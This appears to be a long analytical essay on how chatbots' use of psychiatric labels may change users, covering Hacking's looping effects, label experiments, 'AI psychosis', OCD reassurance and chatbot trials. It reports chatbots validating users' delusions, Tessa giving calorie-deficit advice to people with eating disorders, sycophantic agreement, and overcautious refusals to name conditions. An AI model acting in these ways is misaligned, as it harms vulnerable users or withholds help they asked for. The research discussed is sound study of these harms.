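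In discussing what looping implies, Hacking defended the claim that multiple personality was not "a way to be a person" in 1955, meaning that nobody understood themselves or dealt with friends and employers in those terms. He distinguished this from the claim that nobody had multiple personality then. The difference is clearest for autism, which Leo Kanner described as a condition of childhood in 1943. *Kinds of People* (2006), an earlier text of Hacking's lecture, says that autistic children of course existed before Kanner, but that autism was not yet a way to be a person.

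A rise in diagnoses is poor evidence of looping. An early survey in London found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and by 2007 researchers were citing rates ten times as high. Hacking attributes much of the increase to broader criteria and to schools and doctors looking harder for autism, both of which can raise the rate without any change in the children.

### Does a loop make a disorder less real?

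Hacking originally argued that looping sets kinds of people apart from natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature, such as chemical elements or species. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, replies that a group can be open to a special influence and still be a natural kind. For example, bacteria are a natural kind even though only they respond to antibiotics.

Cooper then separates two ways in which a thing can depend on ideas. A woman who sees pictures of fashionable bodies may decide that she is too fat and lose weight. An idea led to her new shape, but the shape is as objective as any other. The first Miss World, by contrast, may look plump in a photograph to a modern viewer because ideas about bodies have changed, although the photograph has not. Looping is like the weight loss, because the person really changes. Some patients with multiple personality had animal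 personalities and barked, and the barking was real even if they had got the idea from television.

Hacking's second argument relied on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's theory of intention. He argued that people act intentionally under some description of what they are doing, so a new description makes new actions possible, and with them new kinds of people. Cooper responds by imagining Ug, a caveman who lived before language but could still bang flints together intending to make a fire. A description can prompt people to act in a certain way, but they could usually have acted that way without it. For example, someone can stay in bed all weekend after a break-up without ever having heard of depression. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether knowing the word makes this more likely.

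Khalidi challenges the boundary between human kinds and other kinds by arguing that classification can change animals too. People long ago picked out the tamer wolves and bred from them, and over many generations produced dogs, which then required new concepts such as "golden retriever". The wolves didn't need to know that anyone considered them tame. Hacking had argued that awareness of being classified sets human kinds apart, but Khalidi thinks it mainly speeds up the loop between classification and change, so that it can take place within one lifetime. He also concludes that things such as dogs can owe their existence to human classification without existing only in people's minds.

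Hacking conceded part of this. By 2007 he had given up both "human kinds" and "interactive kinds" as distinct classes, though he still held that classifications and people interact. He had never thought that looping made suffering imaginary. In a passage that Khalidi quotes from the 1995 essay, Hacking says that psychiatrists, the media and others had caused multiple personality to spread, and adds, "That does not make the malady any less real." Likewise, if a chatbot's remark deepened someone's low mood, that mood would still be real.

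Jonathan Tsou objects that Hacking infers a strong effect of labels from a weak one. This objection matters more for chatbots, because it concerns how often loops are completed. *Hacking on the Looping Effects of Psychiatric Classifications* (Tsou, 2007) describes the weak effect as people feeling or behaving differently because of a diagnosis, and the strong effect as people changing so much that the definition of the diagnosis has to change too. *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (Tsou, 2025) keeps the term "looping" for the strong effect and calls the weak one "classificatory feedback". Feedback is nearly universal, but a loop requires many people to change in the same direction. Multiple personality met this condition, because by the mid-1980s psychiatrists regarded childhood abuse as an essential part of the diagnosis.

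Tsou also argues that biology can hold a classification steady. A diagnosis of Down syndrome affects a family profoundly, but it doesn't change the child's extra chromosome. The argument is much weaker for depression. In 2007 Tsou based the case for a stable biological basis on the theory that depression involves a shortage of brain chemicals such as serotonin, but that theory has since lost much of its support. Even so, the DSM's core criteria for depression stayed the same from DSM-IV in 1994 to DSM-5 in 2013, while public discussion of depression grew enormously. Any strong loop left those criteria unchanged, but it could have changed the everyday meaning of "depressed", and chatbots learn from everyday writing as well as manuals.

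Despite these objections, the question about chatbots is still worth asking, because a label can change a person whether or not the disorder is a natural kind. Those changes can matter even if the disorder's definition stays the same. When definitions do shift, research becomes harder, which is why Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, advises caution about treating some looping kinds as natural kinds.

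### Reification and looping are different problems

Reification is a mistake about what a category is. Hyman saw it among researchers who treated DSM diagnoses as natural diseases, and the person who wrote the break-up message would make the same mistake if they blamed their sleeplessness on depression. Looping involves a change in the person who is labelled. The first half of a loop, feedback, would occur if that person slept worse because they had started to worry about being depressed.

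Mistaking a diagnosis for a single disease and being changed by the label can happen separately. A researcher might treat depression as a single brain disease in a paper that no patient ever reads, which could waste years of work without changing how anyone feels. A therapist might explain that "depression" is only a convenient name for a group of symptoms, and a client who understood this could still join a support group, start describing themselves differently and change a great deal.

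Reification and a user's adoption of a label also call for different remedies. A chatbot could avoid reification by saying "people sometimes use the word depression for several weeks of low mood and poor sleep" instead of "your depression is causing this", but that wording might still lead the user to adopt the label. Researchers can detect reification by reading the reply, but they would have to follow users over time to find out whether they adopt the label.

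Reification probably makes some kinds of feedback stronger. Someone who believes that a fixed thing inside them causes their low mood has less reason to think that seeing friends will help. In a 2014 experiment, Joshua Kemp and colleagues gave students who had been depressed a sham test that supposedly showed whether a chemical imbalance was responsible. Students told that it was became more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their moods. They blamed themselves no less than the others did, although people often argue that such explanations relieve blame. All the students already knew that they had been depressed, so the experiment tested the effect of a reifying explanation, not the effect of the label itself.

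### What happens to people who receive a label

Experiments on labels have often measured how other people react to the person labeled. In two experiments that Altmann, Haslam and colleagues published in 2024, several hundred participants read about people with mild problems near the threshold for a diagnosis. Some descriptions named a disorder. The label made readers more sympathetic and more inclined to recommend professional help and allowances at work or school. It also tended to make them think that the person had less control over the problem and would take longer to recover.

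These mixed results suggest that if the person told friends a chatbot had mentioned depression, the friends might be kinder and might also excuse the person from a party, even when going would have helped. But the participants were judging strangers, and people may react differently to a label applied to themselves.

Tekin argues in *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects* that Hacking's account leaves out the self, meaning how people understand themselves and tell their own story. Qualitative research fills some of this gap. In 2018 Amorette Perkins and colleagues reviewed dozens of interview studies about receiving a psychiatric diagnosis. Many people said they were relieved to have a name for something that had frightened them, to be able to get treatment, and to stop thinking they were lazy or weak. Others felt the diagnosis had reduced them to a condition or taken away their hope,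 and some had both reactions at different times. People's reactions depended partly on how the clinician delivered the diagnosis and what help followed.

Interviews show what a diagnosis meant to people, but not how they would have fared without one. Most of these people had also seen a clinician, who could answer questions and arrange treatment. When a chatbot suggests a disorder, the user may get a name for their distress without assessment or treatment. The relief could be just as great, but some of the benefits people described in the interviews came from what followed the diagnosis.

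A 2017 experiment by Matthew Lebowitz and Woo-kyoung Ahn came closer to isolating the effect of information on its recipient. Participants took a sham saliva test, and the researchers randomly chose whom to tell that they had a genetic predisposition to depression. Those who were told this reported more symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks than the others did. The test result could not have changed those two weeks, so it must have changed how people remembered or interpreted them. A predisposition is not a diagnosis, but the experiment shows how a label could lead people to give reports that seem to confirm it. If a chatbot suggested depression and then asked about other symptoms, the suggestion could lead the user to report more of them.

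Labels can also change behaviour outside a laboratory. In the 1970s Brian Haynes and colleagues screened workers at a Canadian steel plant for high blood pressure. Among those who learned for the first time that they had it, days off work for illness rose by about 80%, whether or not they began treatment. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so the disease is an unlikely explanation. The workers had apparently begun to think of themselves as ill. This was not a randomised test of the label, and high blood pressure is not a psychiatric diagnosis, but it is a good example of an accurate and medically useful label that also had an unwanted effect.

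### Wider concepts and prevalence inflation

Chatbots are adding to an existing trend. Nick Haslam, who also worked on the experiments with labels, uses the term "concept creep" for the expansion of psychological concepts of harm, such as trauma and mental disorder, to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. This expansion affects which labels people apply to themselves. In a survey of American adults, Jesse Tse and Haslam found that people with broader concepts of mental disorder were more likely to have diagnosed themselves with one. The survey can't show which came first, because people who decide they have a disorder may then broaden their idea of what counts as one.

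In 2023 Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which describes a possible feedback loop between mental health awareness campaigns and reported mental health problems. The two have risen together. The campaigns help some people recognise problems they had missed or hidden, as intended, but other people may interpret milder distress as a disorder. If they then see themselves as ill and avoid things that make them anxious, their anxiety can get worse because they never find out that they could have coped. Reported rates then rise, which seems to justify more campaigns.

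Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis to test. Surveys alone can't confirm it, because better recognition, overinterpretation and a real increase in distress would all raise the reported rates. Some school programmes have left pupils slightly worse off, including one that taught emotional skills to about a thousand Australian teenagers. These results are a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but such programmes do many things besides supplying labels.

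In 2025 Dasha Sandra and colleagues tested one step of the process in a randomised trial of about 200 young adults without ADHD. One group attended an ADHD awareness workshop, and another attended a workshop on an unrelated subject. A third group learned about both ADHD and the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom can make a person notice or feel it. More people wrongly believed that they had ADHD after the awareness workshop alone, and adding the lesson on the nocebo effect reduced this considerably.

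For chatbots, this trial is more relevant than the surveys because it shows that general information can lead people to diagnose themselves, even when nobody suggests that they have the disorder. Gemma gave the same kind of information as an awareness course when it answered a remark about waking up sad with most of the DSM criteria for depression, which the user hadn't asked for. The trial also suggests that a chatbot could reduce this effect without withholding information, by mentioning that most people have some of these experiences and that reading a list of symptoms makes them easier to notice. It is unknown whether this would work in a chat, and it could do harm if it persuaded someone with severe depression to dismiss their symptoms.

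The trial's main outcome was what people believed about themselves, which corresponds to the third of Khalidi's steps. Such a belief may do little damage if it fades within a month, but it could have lasting effects if it leads a student to drop a course.

### The loop that a chatbot could drive

A chatbot could in principle take part in every step of a loop, with the next version of the model in the place of the revised textbook. The evidence is much better for some links than for others:

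| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot names a condition | Direct: models suggested a diagnosis in about a quarter of the replies that Benson and colleagues checked |
| The user adopts the name | Indirect, from the ADHD workshops |
| The user's feelings or behaviour change | Indirect, from sham tests and medical screening |
| The user's later messages contain the name, and the replies change | Indirect: Goel and colleagues changed some replies by adding one sentence about identity |
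| Memory carries the name into new conversations | Chatbots have memory features, but how often they store such labels is not public |
| The text helps to train a new model | Companies often train on conversations, but the effect on later diagnoses is unknown |

The first link has the best evidence but is the easiest to break. Anthropic's Fable prompts already forbid Claude to name a diagnosis that the user has not disclosed. But this rule wouldn't stop a loop that began elsewhere. If a user has picked up the word "depression" from a video or another chatbot and writes "my depression is bad today", Claude may use the word too, and so maintain a label it was forbidden to introduce.

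A chatbot may also be less likely than a doctor to question a label. The doctor in Ontario could refuse to treat his patient as several people, but a chatbot's post-training tends to reward replies that users like, and people may not like a chatbot that doubts their account of themselves. Still, a chatbot could leave open whether the label fits without doubting the user's distress, by asking what the word means to them or whether anyone has assessed them.

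A chatbot's memory could make the label harder to escape. Suppose the person wrote the break-up message in March, adopted the word "depression" for a few weeks and felt well again by June. If the chatbot had stored "user has depression", it might bring up the diagnosis again when the person complained of tiredness in September, even though the obvious explanation was a new baby. A friend would probably remember that the spring had been hard and that it had passed.

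The last link would turn feedback in individuals into something more like Hacking's loop. If thousands of people wrote about ordinary heartbreak as depression, a new model trained on their messages could learn a wider meaning of the word. Their posts could also enter research datasets such as RSDD, which used people's statements about their own diagnoses as labels. Either route could move a chatbot's use of "depression" away from the DSM's definition, even if the manual stayed the same.

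Even in a complete loop, the rate at which chatbots name conditions need not keep climbing. Suppose each new model names a condition in 10% of its replies to distress for reasons unrelated to the loop, and text inspired by the previous model adds a fraction *g* of that model's rate. If *g* is 0.2, the rate goes from 10% to 12%, then 12.4%, and settles at 12.5%. The general formula for the final rate is 10% ÷ (1 − *g*), so a *g* of 0.5 would double the original rate to 20%. The rate would keep climbing until something else stopped it only if *g* reached 1. Nobody knows the real value of *g*. It could be close to zero, because conversations about distress are a tiny part of the training data, and developers filter that data and correct the models afterwards. A developer that noticed too many diagnoses and trained the next model to avoid them would make *g* negative.

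Most of the uncertainty is about the user, because the studies by Benson, Flathers and Goel and their colleagues counted what chatbots wrote and did not follow anyone who read it. Simulated users can't resolve this uncertainty either. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, mention pathologising language and the reinforcement of a "sick role" among the subtle ways AI therapy could do harm. They tested six AI systems in 369 therapy sessions with 15 simulated patients who had alcohol use disorder. A language model tracked the simulated patient's hopelessness and confidence during each session. This method can reveal dangerous replies before a real patient sees them, but if a simulated patient became more hopeless after hearing a label, that would only show a language model's prediction of how people react.

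To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people with mild distress to chatbots that give the same advice with or without naming a condition. They would then need to measure how the users felt, what they did and how they described themselves some weeks later. Asking only whether users liked the reply would not be enough, because a label can be welcome at first and unhelpful later, or the reverse.

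### "AI psychosis" as a label in formation

Since 2025, journalists and some researchers have used a new label, "AI psychosis", for cases in which people developed delusions, or became more delusional, during long conversations with a chatbot. The best-known cases involve suicides and killings. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that the term describes a new disorder. Writing in May, they found anecdotes, case reports and commentaries but no systematic empirical research.

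The definition of AI psychosis is already very broad. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Yeung and colleagues, applies the term to any harmful psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or get worse after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. By this definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after weeks of late-night chats has AI psychosis, even though they haven't lost contact with reality. So does the person who wrote the break-up message, if talking to a chatbot until three in the morning made their sleep worse. Yeung and colleagues suggest that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be more precise but keep the familiar term for simplicity, which shows how a poor label can become established even among people who see its faults.

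Nielsen and Osler object mainly that the label groups people by what their delusions are about. Someone who is convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments. Calling all three "neighbour psychosis" would not help much. Delusions about chatbots probably also occur in several disorders. The published cases seem to include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and brief psychotic episodes from which people recover within weeks.

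Technology has long featured in delusions. In 1810 a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In the early 2000s psychiatrists discussed whether patients who felt that they were webcams had a new form of psychosis. These cases show that a delusion about a new technology doesn't require a new diagnosis. They are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an air loom could not answer Matthews and agree with him, as a chatbot can.

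Whether chatbots cause psychosis is a separate question. Nielsen and Osler suggest that if chatbots could cause it in people with no existing vulnerability, there would probably be many more cases, given how many people use them. This argument is weak. Roughly 25 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would do so in a year even if chatbots had no effect. A 1% increase would add 2,250 cases, which nobody would notice without a careful study. Cases among users are also weak evidence that chatbots do cause psychosis, because many people will become psychotic while using one by coincidence, and some may use it more because they are already becoming ill.

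The label "AI psychosis" could affect people before anyone settles these questions. Nielsen and Osler worry that it will turn unusual but understandable experiences, such as falling in love with a chatbot that a company designed to be lovable, into symptoms. They also fear that users will hide such experiences from relatives and doctors to avoid being thought psychotic. Clinicians would then see mainly the severe cases, so people's efforts to avoid the label would make "AI psychosis" look more severe than it is. This fear is reasonable, but no data yet show that this is happening.

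The clearest reaction so far has come from companies. Nielsen and Osler think a provocative term can draw attention to how companies design chatbots. They report that public anger about sycophantic chatbots apparently led OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, and that the company restored some warmth within weeks because users complained. In Khalidi's account, people other than those classified can complete part of a loop. Here, a label for users may have changed the chatbots, which could change what happens to users later.

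Steenstra and colleagues use the term "AI Psychosis" in another sense, to mean a failure in which the chatbot confirms a patient's delusions. In their study, this could occur without a human user. A journalist, a psychiatrist and a software tester could therefore each report a rise in AI psychosis while counting different things.

Nielsen and Osler propose their own term, "existential drift", for a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and shared with others. A chatbot can seem like another person but has no independent view of the world, so the user may feel in touch with a common reality while moving into a private one. This can happen without psychosis or even a false belief. The term draws attention to the user's relationship with the chatbot instead of the diagnosis, but researchers would still need a way to tell drift from an absorbing hobby or a religious conversion. Without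 one, people could use "existential drift" as loosely as the term it is meant to improve on.

Doctors can take chatbots into account without a new diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) says it is far too early to add chatbot-related disorders to the DSM or ICD, but recommends that clinicians ask about chatbot use whenever symptoms appear or get worse. A doctor who learns that a patient has been awake until dawn discussing secret messages with a chatbot can treat the sleeplessness and the psychosis without deciding whether "AI psychosis" exists.

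## When does a chatbot need a diagnostic category?

A doctor can leave open whether "AI psychosis" exists because the answer wouldn't change what the patient needs that week. Other diagnoses do change what a patient needs. The reassurance that helps someone who can't stop crying could make things worse for someone who can't stop washing their hands, even if both are equally distressed.

### What a name lets people find

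The best argument for diagnostic categories is that they help people find relevant research. Researchers have mostly chosen patients for treatment trials by diagnosis, so what they know about which treatments work, and how an illness usually develops, is organized by disorder and is hard to look up without the disorder's name.

Language models have learned much of this index. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 98.5% of replies to general and therapy questions about borderline personality disorder recommended dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to handle intense emotions. For chronic insomnia, 91.7% recommended a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) designed for sleep. The choice of treatment matters because common-sense advice can be wrong. A friend might tell a bad sleeper to go to bed earlier, whereas this therapy often has people spend less time in bed.

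The index is less useful for drugs. The models rated sertraline, an antidepressant, at 3.0 for OCD and 2.9 for generalised anxiety, on a scale that runs up to 3. A chatbot that confused the two conditions might suggest the wrong therapy but would probably mention the same drug.

A diagnosis also gives people access to care. Insurers and clinics want a clinician's opinion, so a chatbot can't provide that access directly, but it can help someone ask for the right assessment. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, cites research showing that people with OCD often wait more than ten years after their first symptoms for a diagnosis, and that up to 75% of US cases go undiagnosed. Many people think OCD is about tidiness, so someone tormented by unwanted thoughts of hurting a child may never connect those thoughts with OCD, and may be too ashamed to ask. Delay is harmful in eating disorders too,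 because the chances of recovery fall as the illness goes on, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*.

Names also help people find one another. Barkhuff, who has OCD, points to informal subtypes such as "harm OCD" and "scrupulosity" (obsessions about sin or morality), which lead people to others with similar fears and give clinicians a better idea of where to start. These subtypes aren't formally recognized, so a name can evidently help in these ways without being an official diagnostic category.

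### When reassurance feeds the problem

OCD is the strongest example of a condition that changes what a good reply is. A person might fear that their hands are contaminated and ask someone whether they are clean. The answer brings relief, but the doubt returns and they ask again. In exposure and response prevention, the main psychological treatment, people face the fear without the ritual that relieves it, and they learn from seeing that the catastrophe they expected doesn't happen.

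Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that an answer that ends the uncertainty too early could prevent this learning. Relatives eventually tire of answering, but a chatbot will usually answer again, and the user can rephrase the question until the reply fits the doubt exactly. Barkhuff read 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, and 31 described compulsions involving AI, mostly asking for reassurance, confessing or asking for decisions. One person now took their questions to ChatGPT instead of their friends, and thought the friends believed they were getting better as a result.

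These posts show that the behaviour exists, but only one researcher coded them and the sample wasn't random. Zaboski and colleagues say no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. They base their argument on its similarity to reassurance from relatives, which is often associated with worse symptoms.

A chatbot may not need to know that a user has OCD to avoid reassuring them repeatedly. Barkhuff's suggestions include declining to answer questions that a user keeps asking and pausing conversations that have lasted for hours, both of which depend on behaviour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) labels some of its test scenarios "OCD", but one of them checks whether the AI keeps reassuring someone who keeps asking, and a tester could still run it with the diagnosis removed.

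Attending to behaviour would also identify people outside the diagnostic category. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-twenties who came to depend on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations and make decisions, and who felt increasingly uncomfortable doing these things alone. Her diagnoses were generalised anxiety and major depression, so a rule that applied only to OCD would not have covered her.

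But repetition alone is not a reliable sign. The parent of a feverish baby might ask the same question five times in a night because the temperature keeps changing. Zaboski and colleagues distinguish reassurance seeking from ordinary requests for support by its function, which is to settle a doubt that comes from an intrusive thought. A chatbot could look for a similar pattern, in which the user asks again although nothing has changed and the relief never lasts.

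A chatbot can notice that a user keeps asking for reassurance only if it can see the earlier questions, and a user may start a new conversation each time. If the user writes "I have OCD", the chatbot has reason to be careful from the first question. Developers also need the category when they design a rule about reassurance, because the idea that reassurance can do harm comes largely from studying people with OCD. The chatbot can then follow the rule without deciding who has the disorder.

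Even a correct diagnosis can be too broad to determine the reply. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD, patients retell the trauma in detail and stay with the fear. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this treatment, with three other models grading the replies. All four scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe scenarios, three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tried to calm patients in the middle of the exercise, offered false reassurance or referred them to crisis lines.

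The same patient might welcome a calming reply after a nightmare. The chatbot needs information about whether an exercise is under way, which a PTSD diagnosis doesn't provide.

### Diet advice and the Tessa chatbot

Tessa began as a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* notes that Tessa's original programme of eight ten-minute conversations based on CBT reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk young women. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association was about to close its helpline and was promoting Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, then tried the chatbot.

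According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, counting calories, keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and taking weekly body measurements. Fortune (2023) reports that the association took it offline within days. Michigan Public (2023) attributes the advice to AI features added after the researchers designed the original chatbot.

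A rule against giving anyone a calorie target would have been safer than relying on Tessa to recognise eating disorders, and it requires no diagnosis. An eating disorder organisation was offering the chatbot to people worried about food and weight, so almost any user might have been vulnerable. Some users also posted screenshots in which Tessa kept recommending dieting even after they had told it about their eating disorder, according to BBC News (2023).

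A general-purpose chatbot can't adopt that rule so easily, because some of its users have good medical reasons to lose weight. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) starts from the problem that the same advice can be fine for one person and harmful to another. People with eating disorders may not see their goals as harmful, so a chatbot can't rely on them to disclose a disorder. Their messages may contain other clues, such as guilt after eating, fear of gaining weight, anxiety about meals with other people, or slang from pro-anorexia communities.

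These clues are narrower than a diagnosis and also appear in people without one. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warns that replies to seemingly neutral questions about healthy eating can encourage intrusive thoughts about food in any vulnerable user. Calling an ordinary snack "bad" could be unhelpful to many people who would never meet the criteria for anorexia.

Sometimes nothing in a person's tone or goal suggests a risk, as when a 25-year-old woman who had anorexia at 17 cheerfully asks for a calorie target before a wedding. If she adds "I used to have anorexia", the chatbot learns more about the risk from those words than from the rest of her message. This is a good case for using a diagnostic category, but she supplied it herself, and the chatbot only has to take it seriously.

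### Agreeing with a delusion

A chatbot that agrees too readily can also strengthen a delusion, and users with delusions are unlikely to name the diagnosis themselves. In *Lost in Delusion* (June 2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues tested how models respond to people who are both distressed and deluded. They used 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional people with delusions on one of three themes: a conscious or godlike AI, emotional dependence on an AI, or a spiritual mission.

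A language model played each person for 16 turns, starting calmly and ending with talk of self-harm, suicide or harming others. It also played the same person with the same level of distress but no delusion, so that the delusion would be the main difference between the conversations. The study covered six models and 4,200 conversations. Another model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

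Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Some of the smaller models were also much less likely to suggest help when there was a delusion. Once the person talked about harm, OLMo-3-7B suggested professional or other support in 8.3% of turns with a delusion, compared with 37.2% without one. Haiku, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested support more often when there was a delusion.

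The failing models had detected the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues asked models to rate it during the last four turns, the models rated it "moderate" at least 88% of the time, with or without a delusion. But the failing models kept accepting what the person said, and the more turns in a row a model had accepted a delusional premise, the less likely it was to suggest help.

The researchers then tried several remedies on the four weaker models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made harmful replies less common overall, but not when the user was deluded. The most effective remedy had the model judge whether the user held a delusional belief and then write itself advice on how to respond. This significantly reduced agreement with the delusion but didn't fully restore how often models suggested help. The models' judgements were also unreliable. OLMo missed 80% of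 the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the non-delusional turns.

These results are good evidence that attending to distress is not always enough. But the extra thing to recognise was a delusion, a symptom of several disorders. Nobody in the experiment had to tell schizophrenia from bipolar disorder, and doing so wouldn't have changed the immediate advice, which was to acknowledge the person's fear without endorsing the belief and steer them towards help.

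Delusions are themselves hard to identify. Two raters with clinical training labeled a sample of the simulated messages for whether a delusion was present, and their labels matched the intended ones with a kappa of only 0.57. Real cases are further complicated because someone who feels called by God may be religious rather than delusional.

A chatbot can solve part of the problem without identifying anything about the user, by refusing to tell anyone that it is conscious or that they have a divine mission. Haiku and GPT-5.5 were reliable without instructions to look for delusions, so their training may have instilled a similar rule. But this rule would not be enough if someone decided to stop taking their medication because of such a belief. The chatbot would then have to notice what the belief was leading to. The people in the study were simulated, so the study can't show how much any of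 these replies would help or harm a real person.

### Did categories help in the Therabot trial?

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot for mental health was organised by diagnosis. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College developed Therabot by training it on simulated CBT dialogues. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that they recruited 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers placed each person in one of these three groups, then randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it for another four.

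After four weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. At four weeks, Therabot users had also improved more on anxiety (by 0.84 standard deviations) and on concerns about weight (by 0.82), which are large effects by the usual rule of thumb.

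The comparison with a waiting list makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. People knew whether they had received the chatbot, and some of the benefit may have come from daily attention or from expecting to feel better. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses.

The trial therefore suggests that Therabot helped, but it can't show that the diagnostic categories contributed. They determined who could join and what the researchers measured, but people in all three groups used the same chatbot. The groups also overlapped. At the start, 142 people met the trial's threshold for depression, 116 for anxiety and 89 for eating disorder risk. These add up to 347 among 210 participants, so at least 69 people, about a third, met more than one threshold.

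Later trials recruited people without using diagnoses. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Compared with nothing, the therapy chatbot lowered depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT lowered them by 0.44. The two chatbots did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Neither significantly improved anxiety or a second measure of depression.

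Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues ran a much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, with 995 Israeli students who reported distress. After 12 weeks, students using an AI platform scored about two points lower than those on a waiting list on both a 21-point anxiety scale and the PHQ-9. They also scored lower on anxiety than students in group therapy, by almost exactly the same margin. The group therapy therefore seems to have done little for anxiety, which makes the AI platform's advantage over it less impressive.

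PTSD symptoms did not differ between the groups. Someone who favours categories could reasonably argue that PTSD needs its own treatment, not just general support. However, the researchers had not selected students for PTSD, so many may have had few symptoms to begin with.

*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women that compared plain GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively in an empathetic, non-judgmental and trauma-sensitive manner, and a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the supportive group than in the other two. This is small but direct evidence that changing how a chatbot listens can help.

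A chatbot for a specific condition can have promising results too. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a trial of 60 people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Over three months, average symptom scores fell from 4.0 to 3.1 with a single chatbot session and from 4.0 to 3.7 without it. The trial did not include a general-purpose chatbot for comparison, so the value of the condition-specific design is unknown.

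*AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports a trial that found no benefit for people around the time of pregnancy and birth. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations across ten trials on depression, but an effect close to zero across eight trials on anxiety. BN and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the benefits were gone three months later.

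### "Do I have depression?"

If the person who wrote the break-up message asks this outright, a chatbot that replies only "I can't diagnose you" avoids a mistake. But the person still doesn't know whether to see a doctor, and may turn to an online quiz instead.

A flat yes or no would be risky too. The earlier hypothetical model's depression flags were right only about 20% of the time when one user in ten was depressed. People who ask the question are probably more likely than most to be depressed. If 40% of them were, about 60% of those the model flagged would have depression, and so would 17% of those it cleared.

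So the chatbot could reply that this might be depression, but that two symptoms three weeks after a separation aren't enough to tell, and then ask about other symptoms. If the person had most of them, had felt this way since long before the break-up and could no longer get to work, the chatbot could fairly answer, "This sounds a lot like depression, and a doctor can check." Refusing to say so then would withhold useful information the person had asked for.

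The harm in refusing to name a condition depends on what the name would lead to. For a mild low mood after a break-up, the first steps are much the same whatever it is called: protecting sleep, seeing people, and going to a doctor if it doesn't lift. Binge-eating disorder, however, has a specific approved drug, which models seldom mentioned to affected people who asked an open question. Of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested, 25 recommended the drug every time to clinicians and never to the affected person. Some caution is sensible because the drug is a stimulant, but people can't ask their doctor about it if they don't know it exists.

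Asking about a diagnosis can also be part of the problem. Someone with OCD might ask "do I have schizophrenia?" every night, and getting a careful, probabilistic answer each time could become another ritual. The chatbot should answer the first time, but by the tenth it would do better to point out that the person keeps asking and suggest talking to a therapist about that.

Anthropic's rules against diagnosing give Claude some room to discuss a diagnosis when the user asks about it by name. But someone who has violent intrusive thoughts and knows OCD only from jokes about tidiness will probably ask "am I dangerous?" The Fable prompts would then stop Claude from mentioning OCD, the term that would let them look up the right treatment.

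## What could a chatbot be trained and tested on instead?

A rule against naming disorders removes one kind of bad reply, but a developer still has to decide what a good reply is. Five tests help to compare the possible targets:

1. Agreement: different people who read the same conversation reach the same verdict.
2. Degree: the target separates a bad week from a disastrous month.
3. Consequence: knowing the answer changes what the chatbot should do.
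4. Identity: the chatbot can pursue the target without giving the user a new idea of who they are.
5. Visibility: someone can check the result by reading the transcript.

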